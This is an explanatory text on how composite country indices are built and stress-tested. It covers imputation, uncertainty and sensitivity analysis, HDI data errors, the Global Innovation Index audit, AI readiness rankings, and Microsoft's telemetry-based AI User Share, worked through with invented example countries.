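Replacing missing values with the mean pulls weak countries towards the middle and makes the indicator vary less than it really does. If a third of countries have a gap, the variance after filling is a third lower than among the observed figures, so the indicator has less influence on the ranking. Microsoft uses regional averages for some countries in its AI User Share, which is a milder version of this method.

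Regression predicts the missing figure from indicators that the country does have:

predicted value = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k

The builder estimates the b's from countries with complete data. In the example, AI use rises by two points for each extra point of connection, so the regression would predict an impossible −5% for a country with 70% connected. Regression also places every filled-in country exactly on the line, although real countries scatter around it. Adding a random error of the right size to each prediction restores the scatter. Expectation-maximisation handles many gaps at once. It fills them using a first guess at the averages and correlations, re-estimates those from the completed data, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

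A single imputed figure looks as certain as a real observation. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling each gap several times with random draws and computing the index for each completed dataset. If five draws put AI use in Ostrin between 1% and 5%, its score ranges from 0.38 to 0.42, but it still ranks fourth in all five datasets.

A builder can also drop every country with missing data. The OECD says this gives unbiased results only if the dropped countries are a random subset, and cites a rule of thumb against doing it when an indicator lacks more than 5% of its values. In the Technology Achievement Index, dropping these countries would leave 34 of the 72 and remove all of the bottom 25. It could also change the scores of the remaining countries, because the lowest values, the averages and any PCA weights would be calculated from a richer group.

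Nearly all these methods assume that the gaps are random after accounting for the observed data. If Ostrin skipped the survey because it has unusually few AI users for its level of connection, even 3% is too high. Correcting that estimate requires an assumption about how much lower the true figure is. A builder can try several assumptions, for example by halving every imputed figure, and see which ranks change.

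### Recomputing the index many times

Uncertainty analysis varies all the doubtful choices together. The method in the OECD handbook works like this:

1. List the choices on which reasonable builders could differ, such as how to fill gaps, scale the indicators, weight them and average them.
2. Give each option a probability, for example one third for each of three ways of averaging.
3. Draw one option at random for every choice, and compute the whole index with that combination.
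4. Repeat this many times, usually thousands, and record every country's rank each time.
5. Report each country's median rank and the interval that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.

Varying one choice at a time would be simpler, but it would miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. To summarise the movement of the whole table, the OECD uses the average shift across all M countries:

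average shift = (1/M) Σ |published rank − recomputed rank|

A rank interval shows only how much a country's rank depends on the choices the builder listed, so a builder who lists fewer choices will usually get narrower intervals. The interval is not a margin of error, because a composite index has no true value.

Two countries' rank intervals can overlap even when one country is ahead in every run. Velmar might rank between 10th and 20th and Pelland between 12th and 22nd, with Velmar always ahead because the same choices help or hurt both. The share of runs in which one country beats the other is a better guide to their order than whether their intervals overlap, but few index builders publish it.

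### Finding the choice that matters

Sensitivity analysis works out how much of the movement each choice causes. The usual measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. If Y is a country's rank and X_i is one of the choices, the first-order index is

S_i = V(E(Y | X_i)) / V(Y)

To calculate the first-order index of a choice, one fixes that choice at each of its options in turn and averages the country's rank over all the other choices. The first-order index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the country's rank. Paruolo and colleagues used the same formula to measure an indicator's influence, but with variation between countries rather than between versions of the composite index.

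The total index also includes the effects that a choice has only in combination with others:

S_Ti = E(V(Y | X_~i)) / V(Y)

X_~i means every choice except i. The analyst fixes those choices, measures how much the rank varies when choice i changes, and averages the result over all settings of the other choices.

Suppose Velmar's builder can use an arithmetic or a geometric mean, and equal or expert weights, with all four combinations equally likely. Velmar comes 9th with a geometric mean and expert weights, and 5th with any other combination. Across the four combinations, its average rank is 6 and the variance is 3. Its average rank is 5 with the arithmetic mean and 7 with the geometric mean. These two averages have a variance of 1, so the first-order index for the type of mean is 1/3. With equal weights, the type of mean doesn't change the rank, so the variance is 0. With expert weights,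 the ranks are 5 and 9, so the variance is 4. The average of these two variances is 2, which is divided by the overall variance of 3 to give a total index of 2/3.

The choice of weights has the same two values. The first-order indices add up to 2/3 because the other third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two choices. The total indices add up to 4/3 because the interaction is counted in both.

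A builder who can settle only one choice should settle the one with the highest first-order sensitivity index, because that is expected to reduce the variance most. If a choice has a total sensitivity index of zero, the builder can pick any option without affecting the result.

### The Technology Achievement Index

The OECD handbook applies both techniques to the Technology Achievement Index. The index has eight indicators in four pairs:

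- **Creation of technology:** patents granted to residents and royalties received from abroad, both relative to population.
- **Recent innovations:** internet hosts relative to population, and high- and medium-technology products as a share of goods exports.
- **Old innovations:** telephone lines and electricity use relative to population, both in logarithms.
- **Human skills:** average years of schooling, and university enrolment in science, mathematics and engineering.

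The first analysis covers the top 23 countries, which have no missing data, and varies five choices. The indicators can enter as min-max scores, z-scores or raw values. All eight indicators can be used, or one can be left out. They can be combined with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or a Condorcet-type ranking. The weights can come from expert budget allocation, paired comparisons or the benefit-of-the-doubt method. The fifth choice is which of 20 experts supplies the weights when either of the first two methods is used.

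Averaged over all the runs, the shift from the published ranking was almost three places. In some runs with the Condorcet-type method it was as much as nine. The second analysis covers all 72 countries, always uses an arithmetic mean, and adds a choice between two ways of filling gaps. These are the Sobol' indices for the average shift:

| Choice | First-order, 23 countries | Total, 23 countries | First-order, 72 countries | Total, 72 countries |
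|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 0.245 | 0.425 | fixed | fixed |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Imputation | no gaps | no gaps | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In the first analysis, the choice of aggregation method mattered most on its own. South Korea, for example, had the second-most patents per head of the 23 countries but the fewest internet hosts. With equal weights, it ranks 5th under an arithmetic mean and 16th under a geometric mean. However, half of the variance came from interactions between choices, and the total sensitivity index, which includes these interactions, is slightly higher for leaving out an indicator than for aggregation. The Netherlands ranked about 6th with a geometric mean and weights from expert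 budgets, but about 16th with a Condorcet-type ranking and weights from paired comparisons.

Countries in the middle of the table moved more than those at the top and bottom. The OECD concludes that the index is not a robust measure of technology achievement if the options reflect real disagreement among experts about how to build it.

The ranking was much steadier when the index always used the arithmetic mean. Weights and the choice of expert then caused most of the movement. Imputation caused almost none, even though one method estimated 234 patents per million people for Malaysia, about as many as Germany had. The effect was small partly because Japan had 994, which stretches the scale. With min-max scores and equal weights, 234 patents add only 0.03 to a country's score. An imputation error could have a larger effect in an index with fewer indicators or no such outlier. The average shift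 over 72 countries is also a poor guide to the shifts of the few countries with the most missing data.

### Errors in the data: the case of the HDI

Both of those analyses take the observed data as correct. In 2011 the economists Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, estimated how much errors from three sources affect the HDI. They studied 99 countries from 1990 to 2006, when the index was still a simple average and UNDP sorted countries into three categories: "low" (below 0.5), "medium" (0.5 to 0.8) and "high" (0.8 or above).

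To measure data revisions, they compared the figures that UNDP had used in each year's report with the revised figures for the same year that it held in 2006. If h_t is the formula in force in year t, x_it the original data for country i and x^R_it the revised data, the variance of the error over T years is

σ_i² = Σ_t [h_t(x_it) − h_t(x^R_it)]² / (T − 1)

The standard deviation averaged 0.026 and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. Errors tended to be larger in less developed countries. Even old figures kept changing. UNDP's 2000 report put Portugal's 1975 HDI at 0.73, below Venezuela's, but its 2006 report raised it to 0.79, well above Venezuela's.

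To measure the effect of changing the formula, Wolff and colleagues ran the same revised data through the three formulas that UNDP had used since 1990. The resulting standard deviation averaged 0.072, nearly three times as large.

The third source was the thresholds, which UNDP had left at 0.5 and 0.8 while it changed the formula. Morocco and Egypt were closest to the lower threshold in 1990, with scores of 0.49 and 0.50. The newest of the three formulas changes their 1990 scores to 0.54 and 0.56, so a threshold that kept the original standard would be 0.55. By the same reasoning, the upper threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.70.

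| Source of error | Countries in the wrong category |
|---|---|
| Data revisions | 11% |
| Changes of formula | 21% |
| Outdated thresholds | 34% |

Wolff and colleagues also simulated the 2006 ranking 10,000 times with random errors from the first two sources combined. On average, a country's simulated rank was nine places from its published one, and the 95% interval ran from about 21 places below to 20 above.

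The 11% is the most reliable of these results, though it is probably too low because later revisions would add to the error. The other estimates rest on more debatable assumptions. UNDP changed the formula to improve it, so treating the old versions as equally good alternatives exaggerates the error, as Wolff and colleagues partly acknowledge. The formula also accounts for 86% of the variance behind the figure of nine places. The simulation appears to give each country its own random error, but a new formula moves many countries in the same direction, and such shared shifts affect scores much more than ranks. The 34% is valid only if UNDP should have preserved its 1990 standard. A referee proposed choosing thresholds that keep as many countries as possible in their original category, which would have meant thresholds of 0.62 and 0.76.

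The case against sharp categories doesn't depend on any of these percentages. Mauritius scored exactly 0.800, so it had an even chance of belonging in the "medium" group, however small the error. The same is true of India at 0.700 in 2026. Categories can also affect the prices countries pay. From 2001 the drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90% to countries in the "low" group and 75% to those in the "medium" group.

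Errors in an index also distort research that uses it to explain something else, such as economic growth. If the errors are random, the estimated effect shrinks by the factor

V(true index) / [V(true index) + V(error)]

For the HDI, Wolff and colleagues put this factor at 0.97 for data revisions and 0.86 for formula changes. Errors in health, education and income partly cancel out in the HDI, so the problem is worse for a researcher who uses only one of those components.

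Wolff and colleagues urged the UN to stop sorting countries into categories. The Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011) reports UNDP's reply that it had systematically revised its methods and that the new methodology and classification were robust. UNDP had introduced a new formula in 2010, but a new formula does not address later revisions to the data, and Wolff and colleagues count formula changes as a source of error. UNDP still uses categories, and now has four. Two of its current thresholds, 0.550 and 0.700, happen to equal those Wolff and colleagues calculated, although theirs were for an older formula.

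### An audit of the Global Innovation Index

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which wrote the handbook with the OECD, audits indices at the request of their makers. It has audited the Global Innovation Index 15 years in a row. The 2025 edition ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators in seven groups, or "pillars". Five pillars measure inputs to innovation and two measure outputs, and each set counts for half of the score.

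Lagüera González and colleagues recomputed the index 5,000 times. They varied the weight of each input pillar between 10% and 30% of the input half, and the weight of each output pillar between 40% and 60% of the output half. They used both arithmetic and geometric means. They left missing values blank, filled them by expectation-maximisation, or filled them from the most similar countries.

The 90% interval was less than ten places wide for 85 of the 139 economies, and wider than 20 places for seven. Brunei, in 88th place, had the widest interval at 33 places, followed by Seychelles (75th, with an interval of 29 places), Madagascar (120th, 26), Botswana (87th, 24), Malawi (125th, 23), and Bahrain and Ghana (62nd and 101st, 21 each). The auditors say that readers should not take these seven ranks at face value. Most of the economies sensitive to how gaps are treated have a rather large share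 of missing data. So although imputation hardly affects the ranking as a whole, it can greatly change the ranks of individual countries.

Up to 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the improvement to a stricter inclusion rule, which requires a country to have at least 66% of the input data and 66% of the output data. The rule is sensible, but it works partly by excluding the countries that are hardest to rank. Six countries newly qualified in 2025, and two of them, Seychelles and Malawi, are among the seven with very wide intervals.

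The auditors also report that every published rank lies within its 90% interval. This is a weak test, because they centred the simulated weights on the official ones and included the official formula and treatment of missing data among the options. The simulations did not vary the list of indicators, the normalisation or the treatment of outliers, and they used data from which known errors had already been removed. Leaving out an indicator was one of the most influential choices for the Technology Achievement Index, and data revisions clearly affected the HDI, so these intervals probably understate the full uncertainty.

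Even so, the intervals help readers avoid making too much of small changes, and Lagüera González and colleagues advise consulting them before concluding that a country has risen or fallen between editions. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) again covers 139 economies, and a move of four or five places since 2025 may not reflect any real change in a country.

### Stable rankings of the wrong thing

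None of these tests can show that an index measures what it is meant to measure. Lagüera González and colleagues call statistical soundness a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good index. Suppose an index of AI access combines ten measures of internet infrastructure. These will probably rank countries in much the same order, so Velmar's rank will change little whatever the weights, the formula or the handling of missing data. The intervals will be narrow, but the index will still leave out the price of a chatbot and the languages it handles well.

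When the OECD removed the telephone and electricity indicators from the Technology Achievement Index, 18 of the 23 countries kept the same rank and the other five moved by one or two places. The OECD took this as a reason to leave the two indicators out. But they are the index's only measures of old innovations, so removing them drops a quarter of the original concept, even though the ranking barely changes.

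Statistical tests can even favour the narrower index. The 2025 Global Innovation Index includes a "youth demographic dividend", which tends to favour African countries and has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. Lagüera González and colleagues accept that it is conceptually important but recommend moving it out of the core index because it conflicts with the other indicators and makes the ranking more sensitive to the weights. They may be right about this indicator, but in an index of AI access the same reasoning could lead a builder to drop the language indicator, as could aiming for a high Cronbach's alpha.

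## AI readiness rankings compiled from published statistics

Most country rankings on AI combine data that other organisations have collected, such as figures on broadband subscriptions, research papers and national AI strategies. This lets their builders cover almost every country without running a survey. The rankings usually measure readiness for AI and include little data on its use.

### Four of the main indices

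Four of the best-known indices come from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Stanford University, and the British news company Tortoise Media.

| Index | Countries | Indicators | Weights | Scaling | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | 195 | 69 in six pillars | Apparently unequal | 0 to 100 | Average for the same region and income group (2024 edition) |
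| IMF, 2023 data | 174 | 29 in four dimensions | Equal for each dimension | Min-max | Left blank, if a country has at least 25% of the data |
| Stanford, 2025 | 36 | 23 in seven pillars | Median of four staff members' choices (2024 edition) | Min-max | Median of all countries (2024 edition) |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 83 | 122 in seven groups | 4% to 26% for each group (earlier edition) | Leading country gets 100 | Estimates, with less weight on sparse indicators |

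The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) compiled for Oxford Insights, is meant to show how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Earlier editions covered only governments' readiness to use AI in public services. Its six pillars are now policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion (roughly, the AI industry and its workforce), and resilience to the harms AI may bring.

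Every pillar had the same weight in the 2024 edition, according to *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira's review of nine indices for the Portulans Institute, a think tank. The 2025 weights seem to be unequal. A simple average of the 2025 pillar scores gives Denmark 80.0 and China 77.2, yet China ranks 8th and Denmark 11th. China scores higher than Denmark only on AI infrastructure and on development and diffusion, so those two pillars probably have more weight than the rest.

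Oxford Insights published the 2025 index in December and replaced it in January 2026 because the first version had incorrect scores and ranks. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) used the first version, which ranked the Philippines 49th and Vietnam 57th. The corrected ranks are 43rd and 45th. Vietnam's rank was therefore off by 12 places, more than the seven-place rise in the headline.

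UCLA's *Data Critique* notes that the 2024 edition left out seven countries with data for less than half of the indicators. All seven are ranked in the 2025 edition, including North Korea, which scores 33.8 for development and diffusion, higher than Argentina (32.1) and Uruguay (31.2). That is hard to believe, and may be the result of using estimates in place of missing data.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF scores each dimension by averaging its rescaled indicators, and digital infrastructure has ten while regulation and ethics has two. A survey question about whether the law can adapt to digital business therefore has a weight of 12.5% in the index, five times the weight of internet users per 100 people.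 Only one of the 29 indicators, which counts papers and patents on frontier technologies, concerns AI directly. Others include fixed telephone lines, tariffs and the reliability of the postal service.

The IMF got equivalent results using principal component analysis, but it applied the method only within each dimension and then added the four results together, so the check did not test the equal weights between dimensions. Its rule on missing data is also lenient, requiring data for only a quarter of the indicators in each dimension, compared with about two thirds in the Global Innovation Index. Even so, nine economies, including Taiwan, lost their overall score when the IMF introduced the rule in December 2024. The IMF advises against using the index for ranking, because several indicators are surveys of people's perceptions.

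Stanford's tool measures "vibrancy", the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) explain that four senior staff members each weighted every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and that the median became the default. Users can also set their own weights. The staff considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries poorly, so a low weight can reflect either low importance or poor data. Both education indicators counted AI degree programmes taught in English, which suits the United Kingdom better than Japan.

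*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and reduced the number of indicators, from 42 to 23 according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. India ranked third, up four places from seventh a year earlier on the new indicators, but up only one place from the fourth place published in the previous edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) announces another update by the end of 2026.

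Tortoise Media's index uses by far the most indicators, 122 from 24 sources according to IP Wave's *Who is Leading Global AI?* (2024). IP Wave also reported that an earlier edition of the index gave research 26% of the weight, commercial ventures 24% and government strategy only 4%. Some indicators measure a country's total AI capacity, while others measure it relative to population or economy. Security Informed (2024) calls these scale and intensity.

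### How much the indices agree

Puerta Pereira compares the indices' methods but not their scores. Levy Yeyati (2025) compares the scores in *Are we ready for AI?*, a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella. He used the four indices above, mostly in older editions, and added the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which covers digitisation in general. The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47. Oxford Insights and the IMF correlated strongly (0.93), as did Tortoise and Stanford (0.88), but the IMF and Stanford correlated weakly (0.32), and Tortoise and Going Digital had almost no correlation (0.05). When he added two indices of AI governance and responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33.

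Levy Yeyati correlated scores rather than ranks, so a few extreme countries can have a large effect. On the Tortoise index, for example, the United States scores 100, China 54 and the United Kingdom 30. As he acknowledges, the correlations also come from different sets of countries. Oxford Insights and the IMF both cover most of the world, rich and poor, whereas a comparison with Stanford can include at most 36 countries. Correlations tend to be smaller when the countries are more alike, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.32 probably overstates how much better the first pair agrees.

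Levy Yeyati also measured the distance between each country's best and worst rank. Of the five countries he singles out, India has the widest spread, 61 places, because it is 4th on Stanford's list and 65th on the IMF's. China's spread is 31 places, Estonia's 30, the United Kingdom's 12 and the United States' 4. (His appendix has the United States 17th on Stanford's list. This must be a slip for first, since its score there is more than twice that of China in second place.)

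Such spreads reflect both real disagreement and differences in the length of the lists. Stanford ranked only 36 countries, so India could not have come 65th on its list. Estonia was 32nd on both the Stanford and the Tortoise lists, but that put it fifth from the bottom of the first and in the top half of the second. Dividing each rank by the number of countries on the list would help a little, but it would be better to rank only the countries that appear on every list.

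Some of the gaps have since narrowed. China ranked 23rd and India 45th in the Oxford Insights edition that Levy Yeyati used, and they rank 8th and 27th in the 2025 edition. Oxford Insights changed the question and most of the framework between the two editions, so these rises are poor evidence that either government became much readier.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the difference between rankings comes from whether they use national totals or figures per head. In Stanford's 2024 edition, the United States led on totals with 70.1 points, followed by China with 40.2. When Fattorini and colleagues divided by population, Luxembourg came first with 46.8, Singapore second with 43.7 and the United States third with 27.3. Tortoise's index also separates the two, and a speaker presenting it at *Brainstorm AI Singapore 2024* (2024) put Singapore first on intensity and the United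 States and China first on scale.

Levy Yeyati's correlations between sub-indices suggest the same explanation. Stanford's research score correlates at 0.86 with Tortoise's but at only 0.02 with the IMF's score for innovation and economic integration. Stanford mostly counts papers, patents and models, which large countries produce in large numbers. The IMF divides research spending by GDP and adds measures of credit, tariffs and freedom of movement. Totals help show which governments could shape the technology, but they show very little about whether an ordinary person in India is better placed to use AI than one in Estonia.

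Min-max scaling strengthens the effect of using totals. In 2023, private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. China therefore scored at most 12 out of 100 on that indicator, and countries with less investment scored lower.

The indices also disagree because their builders define readiness differently. The IMF includes retraining programmes and social protection because it wants to know whether a country could cope with the disruption AI may cause. Tortoise gives most weight to research and business. Estonia, which has a well-run digital government but a small AI industry, ranked 5th in the IMF's index and 32nd in Tortoise's. Neither result is a mistake, but a newspaper that calls both of them "AI readiness" will confuse its readers.

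The rankings also differ in how much credit they give a country for policy documents. In the Oxford Insights index, policy capacity covers a national vision for AI, the resources assigned to it and international cooperation. Serbia and Egypt score 100 on policy capacity, while Switzerland scores 39, less than Ethiopia or Zambia. Switzerland's score is almost worthless as evidence of what the country can do with AI, though it may accurately describe its policy papers. Switzerland ranks 26th overall only because of its scores on the other pillars.

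Announced spending can also raise a country's rank. Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th on the Tortoise index in 2024, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024) quotes Joe White, one of the index's authors, attributing this mainly to $40 billion that the government said it would invest. Such credit may be unwarranted because plans don't reliably turn into services. OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* finds that progress in digital government is concentrated in strategies and frameworks, and that governments are much less consistent in applying them.

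These differences lower the correlations between indices, but shared source data raises them. The indicator lists in Puerta Pereira's review show that the 2024 Oxford Insights index and the IMF index both include government effectiveness, online public services, research spending, mobile subscriptions and internet access. If two indices each average two equally variable parts and share one of them, they will have a correlation of 0.5 even when the remaining parts are completely unrelated. Agreement between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices is closest for infrastructure (0.92), where much of the data overlaps, and weaker for innovation (0.75). Their overall correlation of 0.93 is therefore much less reassuring than it would be if the two organisations had collected their data independently.

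### The United States, first and tenth

The United States ranks first on the Oxford Insights index, the Tortoise index and Stanford's totals. In Stanford's 2025 edition it scores 78.6 against China's 37.0, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. But Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion article, ranks the United States tenth of 24. China is first there with 96.0 points, followed by South Korea with 94.2 and Sweden with 92.5.

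Fierce Network, a telecommunications news outlet, built an index to measure how well an economy can put AI to productive use and keep control of the infrastructure. It gives equal weight to six layers: governance and execution, utilities, connectivity, AI and computing, productive deployment, and operational sovereignty. American strength in AI models and data centres counts in only one of the six. A country gets no points for office workers who use chatbots, and 30% of the deployment layer depends on industrial automation. South Korea has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. China has 166, which statisticians recently revised from 567, but it gains from its total of about two million robots. Many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI, so most people would say this part of the index measures automation rather than AI.

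Fierce Network also gives much less credit for promises than Tortoise does. Infrastructure under construction gets half credit, a financed and formally committed project gets a quarter, and a strategy or announcement without financing gets nothing. The Saudi pledge, which accounted for up to 17 places in Tortoise's ranking, would add little or nothing to the country's Fierce Network score until someone financed it.

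The United States ranks tenth, but the article reports that it would rank third if AI and computing counted for more, and eleventh if physical infrastructure did. It stays tenth with a geometric mean. Only 1.8 points separate Germany in sixth place from Norway in eleventh, and some of the underlying scores are the compilers' judgements. Fierce Network warns readers not to make much of small differences, but then calls the American tenth place "the finding". The article gives good reason to think that a country can lead in building AI and lag in applying it to industry, but much less reason to think that nine economies are ahead of the United States, rather than five or ten.

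### Do readiness scores predict use?

A readiness index should predict later AI use even among countries with similar incomes. Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*, gives average IMF scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. Vota treats these scores as a diagnosis of what poor countries lack, but they could equally be an indirect measure of how poor those countries are.

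Levy Yeyati regressed each index on the logarithm of income per head and an indicator for Latin America and the Caribbean. Together they accounted for 43% of the variation in the IMF index, 39% in the Oxford Insights index and 3% in Stanford's. Income alone accounts for about 78% of the variation in DiGiX, so these three indices have more room to add new information. But his comparison of Latin America with the rest of the world lists 364 countries for Oxford Insights and 308 for the IMF, far more than exist, so some must appear more than once. If the regressions use the same data, their results look more certain than they are.

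That regression tests whether income predicts readiness. It would be more interesting to know whether readiness predicts use, but neither Levy Yeyati nor Puerta Pereira tests this, and no published study seems to do so with income held constant.

The test would not be difficult. If r, y and u stand for readiness, the logarithm of income and later AI use, the correlation between readiness and use among countries with the same income is

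(r_ru − r_ry × r_yu) / √[(1 − r_ry²)(1 − r_yu²)]

Suppose that readiness has a correlation of 0.70 with use two years later, and that income has a correlation of 0.85 with readiness and 0.80 with use. The partial correlation between readiness and use, controlling for income, is then (0.70 − 0.68) / (0.527 × 0.6), or about 0.06, so income accounts for nearly all of the apparent predictive power of readiness.

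The analyst would also have to hold earlier AI use constant. Some readiness indices include measures of current technology use, such as internet use and mobile payments in the IMF's index. Countries that adopt one digital technology early tend to adopt the next one early too, so these indicators could predict AI use even if the skills, laws and strategies in the index had no effect. A first test is possible with existing data, because the IMF index describes conditions up to 2023 and Microsoft (2026) has published estimates of AI use by country for both halves of 2025. Until someone runs the test, the claim that the conditions measured as "readiness" help countries adopt AI remains a hypothesis.

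### The case for measuring readiness

Index builders have a good practical reason to rely on published statistics, which cover more countries than surveys of AI use do. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI but found that the surveys covered too few countries. Published statistics let Iida and colleagues provide at least some information on 195 countries, many of which have no survey of AI use.

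The other argument is that governments can act on the components. The French development agency AFD (2026) presents its index of countries' AI potential as a diagnostic tool for comparing countries and setting policy priorities. The OECD built the OECD.AI Index to track how countries carry out its recommendation on AI. This aim is more modest than ranking national capability, and easier to meet because the recommendation defines what the index should cover.

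Individual indicators are often more useful than the total for deciding what to improve. Iida and colleagues report that 13 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa commit in their AI strategies to monitoring risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. An official in one of the other nine could act on that finding immediately, but would get no help from learning that the country ranks 113th.

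The things governments can change most easily may matter least. WITSA (2026), a federation of technology industry associations, scored 105 economies on 83 indicators in seven pillars. It found that countries differ least, and are converging fastest, in computing power, data rules, strategies and training programmes, which governments can buy or legislate for. Entrepreneurship, meaning new AI companies and the capital around them, had the lowest average score (30.6, against 62.8 for data) and was one of the two pillars most closely correlated with the overall score. WITSA concludes that entrepreneurship, as the scarcest capability, is the decisive one.

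The evidence doesn't support "decisive", because rich countries tend to have more start-ups and more of nearly everything else in the index, which would produce the same correlation. WITSA also reports a rank correlation of −0.86 between a pillar's average score and how closely it tracks the other six, but this is based on only seven pillars and could result from how the scores are scaled. If most countries score near the top of a pillar, their scores vary little, which tends to weaken its correlation with other pillars. If a few countries are far ahead on a pillar, its average is low and its scores are spread out, which leaves more room for correlation.

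Levy Yeyati worries that rankings tempt governments to "invest for the index", for example by publishing strategies they have no budget to carry out. He proposes keeping a conventional composite for comparison and adding a second tool without ranks, in which each country chooses modules and weights to suit its goals. A government could then measure its progress without having to outrank other countries. But it could also choose the modules on which it already does well, as with "benefit of the doubt" weights.

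## Estimates from device data

Readiness rankings don't measure how many people in a country use AI. Microsoft estimates this from telemetry, the usage data that software sends automatically to its maker. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, introduced the resulting measure, AI User Share. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in each of 147 economies.

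The same month, Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) presented the company's first AI Diffusion Report, which had separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and diffusion. Microsoft has updated the user shares three times since. The statistics site Our World in Data (2026) republishes the shares, so many people who quote them have probably never seen the method.

### From a Windows PC to a national share

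In outline, the formula is

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The full calculation is longer. Velmar is a useful test case because its true adoption rate is known. Last month, 1.5 million of its 10 million people aged 15 to 64 used AI, or 15%. These figures and the other inputs below are invented.

The raw data come mainly from Windows PCs and tablets whose owners let them send diagnostic data. Misra and colleagues keep only users who spent at least 90 minutes on the Microsoft product in the month, and look for visits to 19 AI services. These include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek, the Russian assistants Alice and GigaChat, and the Chinese assistants ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen. The paper gives no minimum for AI use, so a single visit may be enough to count someone as an AI user.

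Suppose 720,000 Velmar users send data, 600,000 of them pass the filter, and 120,000 of those visited an AI service. The share is 20%. If 6,000 of the 120,000 light users excluded by the filter also visited one, the share without the filter would be 17.5%. The filter therefore raises the estimate. Misra and colleagues intend this, because someone who rarely uses a PC may be doing everything on another device.

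The second step deals with countries where few users send data. If a country's data-sharing rate a is below the world average A, its figure becomes

blended share = (a/A) × own share + (1 − a/A) × world average share

Velmar's own data put the share of Microsoft users who use AI at 20%, and the worldwide share is 25%. Velmar's sharing rate is 30%, against a world average of 50%, so its own figure gets a weight of 30/50, or 0.6, and the worldwide figure gets the remaining 0.4. Velmar's blended share is therefore 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 25% = 22%. Countries with an above-average sharing rate keep their own figure.

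Next comes the device factor. Velmar has 2.4 million active Windows devices, and Windows has 80% of its market for PCs and tablets, so there are about 2.4 / 0.8 = 3 million such devices, or 0.30 per person of working age. Some countries have more than one device per person, so Misra and colleagues rescale the ratio:

device factor = 0.9 × (ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th percentile − lowest ratio) + 0.1

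Ratios above the 90th percentile are capped at that percentile. If the lowest ratio in the world is 0.02 and the 90th percentile is 1.02, Velmar's factor is 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 = 0.352. Multiplying this factor by the blended share of 0.22 gives the estimated proportion of people who use AI on a desktop device, 0.22 × 0.352 = 7.7%.

Misra and colleagues estimate AI use on phones by multiplying a country's estimated desktop use by its ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which the web analytics company StatCounter publishes. This assumes that AI use follows the same ratio. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the average for its region, they use the regional average instead. Velmar's ratio is 1.5 and its region's average is 1.2, so Velmar keeps its own ratio, and the estimated share of its people who use AI on a phone is 7.7% × 1.5 = 11.6%.

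Adding the two figures would count people who use AI on both kinds of device twice. The last step subtracts an estimate of the overlap:

AI User Share = D + M − D × M

where D is the desktop share and M the mobile share. For Velmar this is 7.7% + 11.6% − 0.9%, or 18.5%. That makes 1.85 million users, 350,000 more than there are.

### What each step does to the estimate

Changing Velmar's calculation one step at a time shows which steps matter.

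| Calculation | Velmar's AI User Share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's method | 18.5% |
| No blending with the world average | 16.9% |
| Actual devices per person (0.30) instead of the device factor (0.352) | 15.8% |
| Half of desktop AI users also use AI on a phone | 15.5% |
| All three changes | 12.0% |

The overlap step has the largest effect here and depends on the least plausible assumption. Multiplying D by M gives the correct overlap only if people who use AI on a PC are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. In Velmar, that would mean only 11.6% of desktop AI users have a chatbot on their phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger but expect only a slight overestimate, though the error could easily be several percentage points.

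The mobile step can also make the estimate drop suddenly. With a regional average of 1.2, the cut-off is a ratio of 2.16. At a ratio of 2.15, Velmar would have an AI User Share of 23.1%. At 2.17, Microsoft would substitute 1.2 and the share would fall to 16.3%, even though phones had become slightly more important. The multiplier also treats a ratio of traffic as a ratio of people. Misra and colleagues concede that its assumptions are hard to validate.

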